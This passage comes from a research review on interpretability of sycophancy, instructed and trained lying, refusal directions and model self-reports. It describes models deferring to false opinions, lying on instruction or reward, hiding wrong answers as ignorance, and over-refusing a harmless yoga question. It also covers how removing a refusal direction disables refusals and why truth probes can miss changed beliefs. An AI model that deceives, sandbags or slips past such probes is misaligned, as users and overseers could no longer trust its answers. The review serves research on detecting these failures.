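"Override" is also a slightly misleading word here. In Wang and colleagues' lens readings, the opinion is there first and the model under pressure then retrieves the wrong choice, without ever developing a strong preference for the correct one. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) gives a similar account of persuasive arguments, finding that they redirect the attention of a few specific heads. A feature that the model builds from the persuasive text as it reads controls this redirection.

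It is less clear how much the source of an opinion matters. In Wang and colleagues' tests on seven models, each model agreed with self-described beginners and self-described experts at rates within 4.4 percentage points of each other. But in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), attributing the wrong answer to a Stanford professor instead of the user raised Qwen2.5-7B's sycophancy from 38% to 84% on questions it had otherwise answered correctly. Llama's stayed at about 51%. Models may give more weight to a cited authority than to users' claims about themselves, and some may do this much more than others.

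Those figures are for immediate answers, which most of the circuit experiments also require. When Qwen could reason first, its sycophancy toward the user's own opinion fell from 38% to 8%, but in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, reasoning raised the rate from 8% to 17%. Feng and colleagues applied a tuned lens at successive points in the reasoning and found that the lean toward the user's answer can grow or shrink.

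### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that a sycophantic model registers that the user is wrong, which the opinion heads alone do not show. The study covers twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differs between prompts with a wrong opinion and prompts with a correct one, and separately how much it differs between false and true statements. Depending on the model, 40% to 87% of the top heads on one measure were also top heads on the other. The overlap with a third measure, based on explicit instructions to lie, was lower in most of the seven models tested, at 25% to 74%.

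The same heads could rank highly for two tasks but be used differently in each. Pandey therefore used path patching, which changes only what one head passes to another head or to the output and measures the effect on the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 such connections in sycophancy and in judging statements had a correlation of 0.993. Across the 216 connections common to sycophancy, judging statements and instructed lying, the correlations were 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, they were 0.988 to 0.995. However, a few strong connections can largely determine a correlation of this kind, and Pandey traced connections between heads in only these two models.

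Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they disabled opinion heads, so the two studies probably found different parts of the process. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Pandey's prompts, which always contain an opinion and differ only in whether it is correct. The comparison therefore picks out heads that respond to whether an opinion is true, not to whether one is present. On this reading, the shared heads help the model resist a false opinion, while the opinion heads pass it on.

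Pandey also asked for agreement on contested questions that have no factual answer. Many of the same heads were active, but they wrote in a direction almost perpendicular to the one they used for factual errors.

#### Does the model know that the user is wrong?

Gemma-2-2B judged isolated statements as accurately with the shared heads disabled as before (70%, compared with 69%). Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. The result also complicates the claim that the model uses these heads to detect errors, because it evidently detects errors just as well without them. Either other components can take over or the heads pass on a judgment that the model makes elsewhere. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 50% both before and after, no better than guessing, so its results provide little evidence about whether knowledge survived.

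In the largest models, patching the shared heads was enough to shift the answer, but disabling them no longer had a reliable effect, which Pandey attributes to redundancy. The heads are therefore a poor single target in these models, where the question matters most.

The shared heads also remained after training that made models less sycophantic. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has the same pretrained weights as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training, and it agreed with false opinions 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1. The number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3, compared with 10.5 in Llama 3.1. The lower starting rate doesn't fully explain the larger rise, which was 28% of the maximum possible increase, compared with 17% in Llama 3.1.

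In a more controlled test, Pandey trained Mistral 7B on pairs of answers in which the preferred one resisted the user. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2%, while a probe trained on sycophancy still transferred to lying roughly as well as before. The training seems to have changed how the model uses the signal the probe detects, but not the signal itself.

### Does the effect come from preference training?

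A common explanation for sycophancy is that people give higher ratings to answers they agree with, and preference training then rewards agreement. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested this in *Not Just RLHF* by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. They applied social pressure by showing each model, before it answered, three responses from other models that all argued for the same wrong choice. When these responses appeared in the user's message, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave up a correct answer on 76% of 400 humanities questions.

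The comparison covered four model families and three kinds of pressure, using questions that both the base and post-trained versions of a model could answer. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the base model gave in at least as often as the post-trained one. The largest reported difference was in Qwen, where the base model gave in on 92% of questions and the post-trained model on 38% when the wrong arguments appeared as the model's own earlier turns. Pretraining is therefore enough to produce the effect, and post-training as a whole more often reduces than increases it. The study compares models only before and after all of post-training, so preference training on its own could still increase the effect.

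The depth is close to the depth Chen and colleagues found for a single user. Copying the last position's state from a run without pressure did nothing at layers 10 to 12, began to restore the correct answer at layer 14, and restored about 97% of the lost probability from layer 18 onward. Attention accounted for the effect, and the feed-forward blocks made no detectable contribution.

Pressure also seemed to weaken existing features more than it activated new ones. Kumarappan and Mujoo took the 100 sparse-autoencoder features that changed most under pressure and reset them to their normal values. This lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points, almost entirely through the features that pressure had suppressed, so those features evidently matter for giving in. But resetting them didn't restore the model's knowledge, since the correct answer gained only 3.5 points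 and the rest went to the other two wrong choices.

Chen and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B head by head. Seven of the top ten early heads and nine of the top ten late heads were the same in both. The answer-retrieval heads had about the same influence before and after post-training, but the average effect of the top opinion heads rose from 0.051 to 0.116. Choosing the ten heads that were strongest in the post-trained model exaggerates this increase, but a fit across all the early heads also showed effects about a third larger after post-training.

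In one study post-training strengthens the opinion heads, and in the other it reduces giving in. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues measured how much of a switch a head accounts for when the model does switch, not how often it switches. They also used a bare assertion ("The answer is (B)") instead of several arguments. Both studies indicate that post-training doesn't build the mechanism from scratch, which fits the earlier finding in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that the heads which follow suggested answers exist after pretraining.

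### When the prompt tells the model to lie

Instructed lying is a cleaner case of a known answer giving way, because the model must have the correct answer available to avoid giving it. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia. Using the logit lens, they found "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in intermediate layers at the chat template tokens between the end of the question and the start of the answer.

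The researchers then disabled components at those positions across 200 examples. Setting the feed-forward blocks to zero anywhere from about layer 1 to layer 15 made the model worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. Blocking attention showed that the template positions take in the subject of the question at around layer 10 and the instruction to lie at around layers 11 to 12, and that the last position reads the result at around layer 13. Disabling 12 of the 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the model's ordinary rate of factual error. The template positions didn't play this role when the model told the truth.

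#### What happens to the truth in the meantime

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the vector from the average representation of false statements to that of true ones at each layer of the same model. They did this once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. The two vectors were nearly parallel at first, began to rotate apart at about layer 9, became perpendicular, and ended up almost opposite. The same pattern appeared when the model was instructed to be sycophantic and when it had to answer questions about left and right from another person's point of view, so the rotation isn't specific to dishonesty.

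Yang and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms its representation to suit the instruction. The geometry also allows a simpler explanation, in which the model leaves the truth where it is and adds the answer beside it. Suppose a layer records truth with strength a in one direction and the model's coming answer with strength b in another, perpendicular direction. The truth direction then points along (a, b) when the model is honest and along (a, −b) when it lies, because lying reverses the answer. The cosine similarity between the two is

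(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

Before the answer forms, b is 0 and the similarity is 1. The similarity falls to 0 when b equals a, and to −0.8 when b is three times a. By then the directions are nearly opposite, although the record of the truth has not changed.

Copying the outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads from lying runs into honest ones both changed the answer and produced the rotation. Yang and colleagues conclude only that the two effects have a common cause. The pattern also appeared when the model was not told to lie but played a salesperson with an incentive to exaggerate. A classifier trained on the layer-by-layer paths of instructed lies and honest answers was 90% accurate at telling those apart and 68% accurate in the role-play setting, where guessing would give 33%.

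Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had earlier found that this model's internal features change most at around layers 10 to 15. A probe predicted the model's True or False answer best at layer 14, whether the instruction was to be honest or deceptive. They inferred that the facts survive and that later layers change the choice of word. The probe can't establish this, because a model that lies consistently always answers with the reverse of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other with its sign flipped.

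### When training rewards a false answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading this ambiguity can be. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the speaker says they are an ally or a rival. Training rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model answers with a letter, and the letter for each value changes on every trial, so the model can't learn a fixed letter for either value. After training, a version of Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals in every test.

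Jayabahu trained a truth probe on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals, scoring it by AUROC (the quantity A in the formula for d′). At the final layer it scored 0.006, far below the chance level of 0.5. For allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned to detect either. For rivals they are opposites, so the low score could mean that the probe had learned to detect the required answer, not that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 from layer 4 to the final layer.

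The example with a and b gives the same result. A probe trained only on honest cases learns the direction (a, b). Its score for a true statement that the model will lie about is a² − b², which is negative when the answer signal b is stronger than the truth signal a. A probe trained on both honest and dishonest cases can learn to ignore the answer.

The inversion therefore shows roughly where the false answer becomes dominant. In Gemma, the ally-trained probe began to fail in the middle layers. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same game, the probe was completely inverted at layers 18 to 21 and recovered very slightly by the final layers.

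The prompt states the secret value, so the successful probe may just be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu built a version where the model must work out the value by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, probes could not decode the value up to layer 16 but decoded it perfectly after that, which is hard to explain as copying. However, in a repeat run the model lied to rivals only about 55% of the time, and three attempts to teach this version by reward failed. Adding the successful probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model changed at most 2 of 1,000 answers to the truth, so although the truth is present in the model, the experiment gives no sign that the model uses it in that form.

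Other studies of trained models found similar results. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied reinforcement learning that taught models to bluff until they gave the same verdict on everything. A fixed probe could still decode the truth. The paper also cites work by Shi and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning damaged models' ability to say "I don't know", but probes from the base model still separated the questions they could answer from those they couldn't. According to Jayabahu, Mallen and colleagues studied models with trained-in errors in 2024 and found that probes in middle layers usually recover the model's knowledge.

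*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) is weaker evidence. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, probes separated honest from dishonest conditions much better in all five models. But the probes test whether the model is in a dishonest condition, not whether it still represents the correct answer. They may also be detecting traces of the fine-tuning itself, a limitation stated in the paper.

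### Comparing the depths

Several of these studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their depths are roughly comparable, although the methods differ.

| Source of the false answer | First sign of its influence | Later sign |
|---|---|---|
| A user's opinion (Chen and colleagues) | Patching the last position works from about layer 12 | The lens shows the false answer from layer 17 |
| Other models' arguments (Kumarappan and Mujoo) | Patching works from layer 14 | The lens favours the false answer from layer 17 |
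| An instruction to lie (Huan and colleagues) | Template positions read the instruction at layers 11–12 | The last position reads the result at about layer 13 |
| An instruction to lie (Yang and colleagues) | Truth directions separate from about layer 9 | The directions are nearly opposite in later layers |

In each case the influence arrives in roughly the second quarter of the network or just after it, several layers before the false answer is ready for output. The mechanisms may still differ, since Chen and colleagues found different heads even for a stated opinion and a simple "Are you sure?".

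### Ignorance, override and changed belief

To test for ignorance, Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and classed the question as known if at least eight were right and unknown if at least eight were wrong. True and false statements were clearly separate in the model's activations when it knew the answers and much less so when it didn't. In the later layers, the activations for unknown questions also formed curved shapes, with no stable truth direction that could rotate. Weak separation from the start is thus a sign that the model has no knowledge to override. However, the test may confuse guessing with a learned misconception, since either could make a model answer wrongly eight times out of ten.

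Sycophancy rates also mix ignorance and override. Feng and colleagues found that, without reasoning, Llama agreed with the user on 73% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong and 51% of those it would have got right. Only agreement on questions the model would have got right can be an override, which is why Chen and colleagues screened their questions so strictly.

The layer-wise evidence suggests the following tests.

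| | Neutral question | Truth in the middle layers | What should restore the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | Wrong or inconsistent | Weak separation at every depth | None of the model's own states |
| Knowledge overridden | Right, unless training rewards lying everywhere | Clear separation even when the answer is false | States from an honest run, or the base model's later layers |
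| Changed belief | Consistently wrong | Statements sorted by the new belief | The base model's states at the statement's positions |

The second column is the easiest to misread. A probe has to be built from cases where the truth and the model's answer differ, or it may not distinguish an override from a changed belief, as happened with Jayabahu's ally-trained probe. Even when a probe can decode the truth, the model's belief may have changed, because fine-tuning could leave an old fact readable after the model has stopped using it. Luo and colleagues' small transformers similarly still represented grammar rules that they no longer followed. The last column is more informative because it depends on what the model uses.

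Researchers have much less evidence about changed beliefs than about overrides, since in most experiments they instruct or reward a model to say something it can still recognise as false. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two versions of Mistral 7B, roughly a "liar" that hides its view and a "fanatic" that has adopted a new one. At the end of the prompt, a probe for intent scored the liar below the base model and the fanatic above it at every layer from 10 to 17. A probe applied after the models had written out their thoughts showed a much larger difference, but the paper notes that these scores reflect the words each model wrote.

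A more direct test would check the model's answers to other questions that depend on the false claim. Suppose fine-tuning trains a model to answer "China" when asked which country Bokaro is in. If the model has only learned a new answer to that question, it should still answer "rupees" when asked what currency shops in Bokaro take. If it now answers "yuan", and inserting the base model's state at "Bokaro" corrects both answers, the fine-tuning has changed what the model represents about the city.

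## Refusal: recognising harm and producing the refusal

A model that answers a harmful request may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the best-known work on refusal, showed that one direction in the residual stream controlled refusal in 13 open chat models, which seemed to make this distinction unnecessary. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B replied to a question about the benefits of yoga that it couldn't provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

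Refusal has some of the strongest evidence for a single-site account. But the direction comes from comparing harmful requests, which these models refuse, with harmless ones, which they answer, so it could represent the harm, the decision to decline or the wording of a refusal. Adding the direction might produce a refusal whichever of these it represents.

### Harm and refusal at different positions

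Models sometimes refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones by mistake. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, sorted requests into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They then compared the model's vectors at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template.

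The vectors at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests, and harmless ones that it wrongly refused lay closer to other harmless ones. The vectors at the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, grouped by whether the model went on to refuse or answer.

The difference between the groups gives a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell them apart. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether the request could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly",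 while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that "No" is an answer in this test, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may simply elicit words that express refusal, whatever they mean in context. Another version of their test supports this. When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". This pushed the model toward saying that the request was harmless, which a representation of harm should not do.

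*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found the same separation in four families of small models, each with a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a public version without the refusal mechanism. Probes for harmful requests had an average AUROC of 0.982, and scores for the versions with and without refusal differed by at most 0.003. Harmful requests can therefore still be decoded from a model's activations after its refusal mechanism is removed.

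Such probes can succeed for trivial reasons. In the original data, every harmful prompt from one collection ended in a full stop and almost no harmless prompt did, so a check of the last character would have separated them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed this punctuation, and the probes also worked on collections they hadn't seen in training. However, two ways of collecting vectors from the same layer gave harm directions 73 degrees apart. Removing one direction hardly affected detection with the other method, so a direction that detects harm well needn't be the one the model uses.

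### Recognition from pretraining, refusal from post-training

The base models that Llorente-Saguer tested recognised harmful requests about as well as their post-trained versions did. In three of the four families, the base model's harm direction worked almost as well after instruction tuning. In Gemma 3, however, the direction turned by 73 degrees. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the base model's direction flagged only 18% of harmful ones in the instruction-tuned version, while a newly fitted direction flagged 75%. Post-training had kept the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts but changed how the model represented it, as SFT probably did with negated statements in OLMo 2.

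Refusal itself depends more on post-training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared directions from the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 3 7B. The base model's direction for harmful as opposed to harmless requests, taken just before the answer, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the post-trained model's refusal direction, about twice what chance would produce. A set of directions for moral content changed much less, with a similarity of 0.757 after SFT and no further change in the later stages.

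Base models show some refusal behaviour too. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post, reported that refusal directions from the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B could also control refusals in the base versions. This is compatible with the OLMo result, and would be even if the models were the same. A base model may respond to a direction that it would rarely produce by itself, and post-training would then have to connect harmful requests to that direction.

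Lindsey and colleagues, writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, found signs of a connection between recognising harm and refusing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fine-tuning appears to have combined features for particular harms, learned in pretraining, into a general feature for harmful requests. In one refusal they traced, features for weapons activated features for harmful requests and for refusals, which promoted "I", the first word of the refusal.

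### A shared harm signal and uneven refusals

If recognition and refusal are separate, a model could recognise harm equally well in two languages but refuse in only one. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its feed-forward blocks consist of many separate networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

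The middle layers were the least tied to a particular language. A probe identified which of six languages a prompt was in with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, the last layer. At layer 11, the directions for harm in English and in the five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, though the harm signal was stronger in English.

At every layer, the average difference between refused and answered requests was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10. The length of this difference grew from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18.

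Kompella and Mahajan then tested how the early signal leads to the late change. They added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and used the logit lens to track the log probability of a refusal word. It rose by 1.70 at layer 10 and was still 0.62 higher at layer 14, but by the output it was 1.31 lower than without the addition. When they added the same direction again at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful ones.

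They conclude that the model carries out the refusal over the course of generation and not in a single pass. The repeated additions support this, because they can change the reasoning the model writes and later attends to. The single addition is weaker evidence, because even without it the refusal word had a log probability of about −38 at the output, or roughly 2 chances in 10¹⁷. The probability may have been this low because the model was about to start reasoning instead.

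Repeated additions of the harm signal restored 93% of refusals at layer 8 but only 29% at layer 14, so the signal has to arrive before the later layers act on it. In this model, the direction at the end that correlated most clearly with refusal rarely caused one, producing a refusal in at most one of five trials.

The refusals may be uneven because the late layers handle each language separately. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language, but at layer 18 at most two were. Attention in the last layer also suppressed refusal. Halving its output restored 54% of the missing refusals and increased perplexity by only 9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model, had similar late components that promoted or suppressed refusal, and it answered 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages compared with 7% in English.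 It doesn't write out reasoning, so it couldn't be used to test the claim about generation.

### What information refusal depends on

A model might refuse because it detects a specific kind of harm or because it makes a broader moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson tested these explanations with pairs of similar requests, such as help with embezzling an employer's funds and help with managing them honestly. The experiment copied the model's internal states from one request to the other, either in full or only along chosen directions. It then measured how much of the full copy's effect each partial copy reproduced on two internal signals, one for refusal and one for moral judgment.

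| Model | Refusal: harm direction only | Refusal: moral directions | Judgment: moral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 33% | 24% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 54% | about 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 85% | 79% |

In OLMo 3, adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, from 46% with three directions to 66% with sixteen, while the effect on refusal stayed at about a quarter. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on harm, not on the broader moral content it uses for judgments. In Llama 3.1, the moral directions accounted for most of the effect on both judgment and refusal. The Qwen2.5 sample of 19 pairs was too small to draw a conclusion.

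The conclusion about OLMo 3 seems too strong. The harm direction and the moral directions together account for at most 57% of the change in the refusal signal, and less if they overlap, so much of what refusal depends on is still unidentified. The 95% interval for the difference between judgment and refusal also included zero. OLMo 3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a separate test, so it is an odd model for studying refusal.

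For the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence is only a correlation. During its reasoning, the refusal direction had a similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral content. When Reblitz-Richardson disabled the refusal direction in two other models, Llama's accuracy on moral judgments fell from 75% to 60%, while OLMo's hardly changed. The same method had therefore found a direction that was mostly about refusal in OLMo but also involved in moral judgment in Llama.

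### Kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests that are incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Most pairs of directions had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. The style of the refusals differed, as some directions produced warnings about harm, while others produced confusion or reminders that the model isn't human.

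Joad and colleagues interpret this as a single control that many directions can adjust. The uniform refusal rates are weak evidence for this, because the researchers chose the steering strength so that the model would refuse nearly all harmful prompts. If two directions have a similarity of 0.5, pushing twice as hard along the first moves the model as far along the second as pushing along the second directly. At high strength, even loosely related directions could therefore have the same effect.

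The features found with sparse autoencoders are more convincing. A small set was active in all kinds of refusal, and a larger set was active in only one or a few kinds. The direction for safety refusals also did not account for many refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, examined a model's refusals of harmful requests and of questions about its own instructions. The directions for these two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart at layer 20 of 42. Disabling the features tied to harmful content reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left the rate for questions about instructions at 100%. Disabling the features tied to self-reference reduced the rate for questions about instructions to 35% and left the rate for harmful requests at 95%.

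The researchers then added the direction for harmful content while the model was declining questions about itself. It still declined more than 80% of the time, but the frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions instead gave at most 2.2 such words per 100 tokens. When asked for its safety guidelines, the model now replied that it couldn't provide information that might harm others. Part of the increase comes from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which the word list included.

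The features most associated with harmful requests concerned procedures at layer 9, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, and apologies and warnings at layer 31. Disabling the layer 31 features sometimes changed the form of a refusal from "I cannot provide instructions" to a statement that the request was dangerous. It also affected the model's answers to questions about itself, whereas disabling the harm features at layer 20 had no clear effect on those answers.

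Khindkar and Povarova think the two kinds of refusal have separate circuits, because their directions take effect at different depths. But the overlap at layer 31 is also consistent with two detectors that feed a shared late stage. The study covers three layers and uses 10 to 20 test prompts per kind, which is too little data to tell which explanation is right.

A lens places the wording of refusals at a similar depth. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) followed 17 refusals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and "sorry" first became the top-ranked word at layer 22 or 23 in every case. The paper notes that this doesn't show where the model decides to refuse. Some refusals contain no such words. *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, found that a model picked a wrong answer when the user signalled a harmful purpose, although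 it gave the right one otherwise. The same recognition of harm can therefore lead a model to refuse in the ordinary way or to withhold the information by answering falsely, which looks like ignorance.

### Refusal in reasoning models

A chat model that doesn't reason in writing has to start refusing with the first words of its answer. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which can change whether it refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four open models with 1,946 prompts. For each prompt they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain, and scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

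If all answers from one chain score 0 and all answers from another score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across the prompt and 0 within each chain, so the chain determines the outcome. Fixing the chain reduced the variation in all four models, and for GPT-OSS-20B the average standard deviation fell to 0.003.

The researchers took 32 prompts per model on which different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes, and restarted the reasoning after each sentence to find where the outcome was settled. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled it. Openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes, and the same openings had broadly similar effects in another model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

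*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the model's internal state at the first reasoning token predicts the final decision well, and that later deliberation has little influence. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who deliberately chose prompts with variable outcomes. Most requests are probably clear enough for the decision to be predictable from the start. A state can also predict a decision without determining it. When Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS-20B reasoning that described harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all seven, and reasoning that described harmful requests as harmless also changed some decisions.

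Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, conclude that refusal in the same distilled Llama model depends jointly on the residual stream and the written reasoning. Information about the decision leaves the network as written text and returns as input, so tracing one pass through the layers can't capture the whole mechanism.

In reasoning models, some token positions are misleading places to measure refusal. *First Token Matters* (2026) used the logit lens at the start of the reasoning and found that the deepest layers favoured words such as "Okay" whether or not the model later refused. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a probe's refusal score dropped sharply as the reasoning ended in poorly aligned models, but dropped little or even rose in better-aligned models such as Qwen3-thinking.

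### Does the direction explain refusal?

Suppose that a model refuses whenever a single number, r, exceeds 1. A detector for weapons adds 2 to r, a detector for fraud adds 1.5, and a detector for requests beyond the model's abilities adds 1.2. Changing r would be enough to control every refusal, which matches what Arditi and colleagues found. But we couldn't tell from r which detector had raised it, or whether a low value meant that the request was harmless or that a detector had failed. In such a model, several upstream computations would all act through the refusal direction.

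Much of the evidence fits this picture. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. Joad and colleagues' shared features could be part of the narrow point, and the more specialised ones could supply the reason and style of the refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson also measured how narrow the last position before the answer is, using the participation ratio,

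(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If three directions vary equally, the ratio is 3. If their variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is about 1.4. At the last position, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in all four models, compared with more than 33 at positions within the text in the three models with reported values. This is less specific to refusal than it sounds, because the token there is the same in every prompt, which by itself reduces the variation.

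Many components can produce a narrow signal. In OLMo 3, the strongest attention head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' measured contribution to the refusal signal, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) found a more localised arrangement for politically sensitive prompts. The signal formed at layers 15 and 16, one head at layer 17 responded to it, and later heads amplified the result. Disabling the layer 17 head only partly weakened five of the six later heads tested, so *How Alignment Routes* doesn't describe that head as determining the answer alone.

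Other methods give different locations. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) attributed refusal in Llama 3.1 8B mainly to feed-forward units in layers 1 to 6 and the last layer, with few in between. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) looked for a narrow band of layers on which the behaviour depends, and found bands between the middle third and the upper half of the network. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's safety adapters also worked best in the middle. Recognition, decision and wording may happen in different layers, and each method may be sensitive to a different one of these steps.

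The narrow-point account would be wrong if refusal could bypass the refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can each control refusal, and that some may belong to distinct mechanisms. This would mean that refusal passes through several narrow points or one wider one.

Copying values between the model's runs on matched requests could test this. Suppose the score of a refusal minus the score of an answer is +3 for a harmful request and −3 for its harmless twin. The researcher first copies only the value along the refusal direction from the harmful run into the harmless one, then, in a separate run, copies everything except that value. If the first copy raises the difference to +2, it accounts for five points of the six-point gap, or 0.83. If the second raises it only to −2, it accounts for 0.17, and nearly all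 of the effect passes through the direction. If the second also accounts for most of the gap, the model has another route to refusal. Repeating this for each kind of refusal and each language would show whether they share the narrow point, and tracing what sets the value in each case would show whether they also share a cause. For reasoning models, the copying would have to cover the written reasoning as well.

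No study has done all of this. I think the existing results favour a bottleneck with several inputs over a single mechanism that explains refusal from start to finish, at least in chat models that don't write out their reasoning. The same may not hold for reasoning models, because in Sarvam-30B the direction that accompanied refusals hardly controlled them.

A model may refuse too little because it no longer represents harm, or because it represents harm but doesn't act on it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these two causes. The first calls for more or better safety data, and the second for a repair to the readout, the step that turns the representation of harm into a refusal. *HARC* (2026) attempts this repair with a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that recognising harm is more likely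 to lead to a refusal.

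## Self-reports: detecting an internal change and saying so

We can check a model's refusal against the request, but we usually have nothing to compare with its statements about itself. A model that says it is unsure may be describing its internal state or only repeating how people in its training data talk. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) got around this by producing the internal state himself and then asking the model about it.

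He calls the method concept injection. For a concept such as bread, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he would inject a "thought" into its mind on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On the injection trials, he added the concept's vector to the residual stream at one layer.

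The experimenter always knows whether a concept was injected, but the model can't infer this from the prompt, which is the same either way. The experiment therefore tests honesty in the narrow sense of whether a model's statement about its internal state is true and depends on that state. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of injection trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

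Detecting an injected concept is more informative than naming it. A vector for bread makes a model more likely to say "bread" even if the model has registered nothing unusual. But the vector is unrelated to the idea of injection, so to answer "yes", the model has to turn a change in its activations into a statement that there was a change. When it wrongly answers "no", the change may not have registered, or it may have registered without affecting the answer.

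### From evidence carriers to gates

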